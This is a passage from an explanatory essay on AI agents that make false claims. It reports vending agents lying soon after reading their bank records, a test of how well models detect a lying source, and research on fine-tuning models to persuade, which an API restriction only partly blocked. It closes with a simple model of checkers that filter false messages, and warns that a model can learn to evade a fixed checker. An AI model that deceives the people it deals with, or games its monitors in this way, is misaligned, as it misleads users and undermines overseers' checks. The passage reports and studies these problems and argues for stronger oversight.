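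Giving agents a way to check facts is not enough to prevent false claims either. The vending agents had access to their bank records and often made false claims soon after reading them. Li and colleagues suggest requiring an agent to check each claim before sending an email, but they haven't tested this. Shi and colleagues also haven't tested penalties for agents that don't do what they announced.

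A more sceptical audience would reduce the reward for lying. Anthropic tested models' scepticism by having them choose routes based on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The models weren't warned that a source might be unreliable, but they could notice when reports contradicted one another. As the unreliable source lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent. The experiment didn't include a liar that learned to avoid contradictions.

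Company rules can block some kinds of training, but they don't stop anyone from training an open model. OpenAI's service rejected the election task when El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on it. They found no similar restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

For training itself, El and Zou propose using automated checks to detect and suppress bad behaviour, but they did not test the idea. One version would discard any winning message that a checker flags as false. Suppose an honest message wins with probability $p$, a false one wins with probability $q$, and the checker catches a false message with probability $c$. If it never flags an honest message, false messages become rarer among the training examples whenever

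$$q(1-c)<p.$$

If honest messages win half the time and false ones win 60 percent of the time, the checker needs to catch only about 17 percent of the false ones to remove their advantage. Even a mediocre checker would therefore help if it missed false claims at random. But a checker is likely to miss some kinds of claim, such as vague promises of quality, more often than others, and training would then favour those. It would be better to keep testing the trained model with new checkers or human reviewers, since a model can learn to get past a fixed checker much as an adversary learns to beat a frozen opponent.
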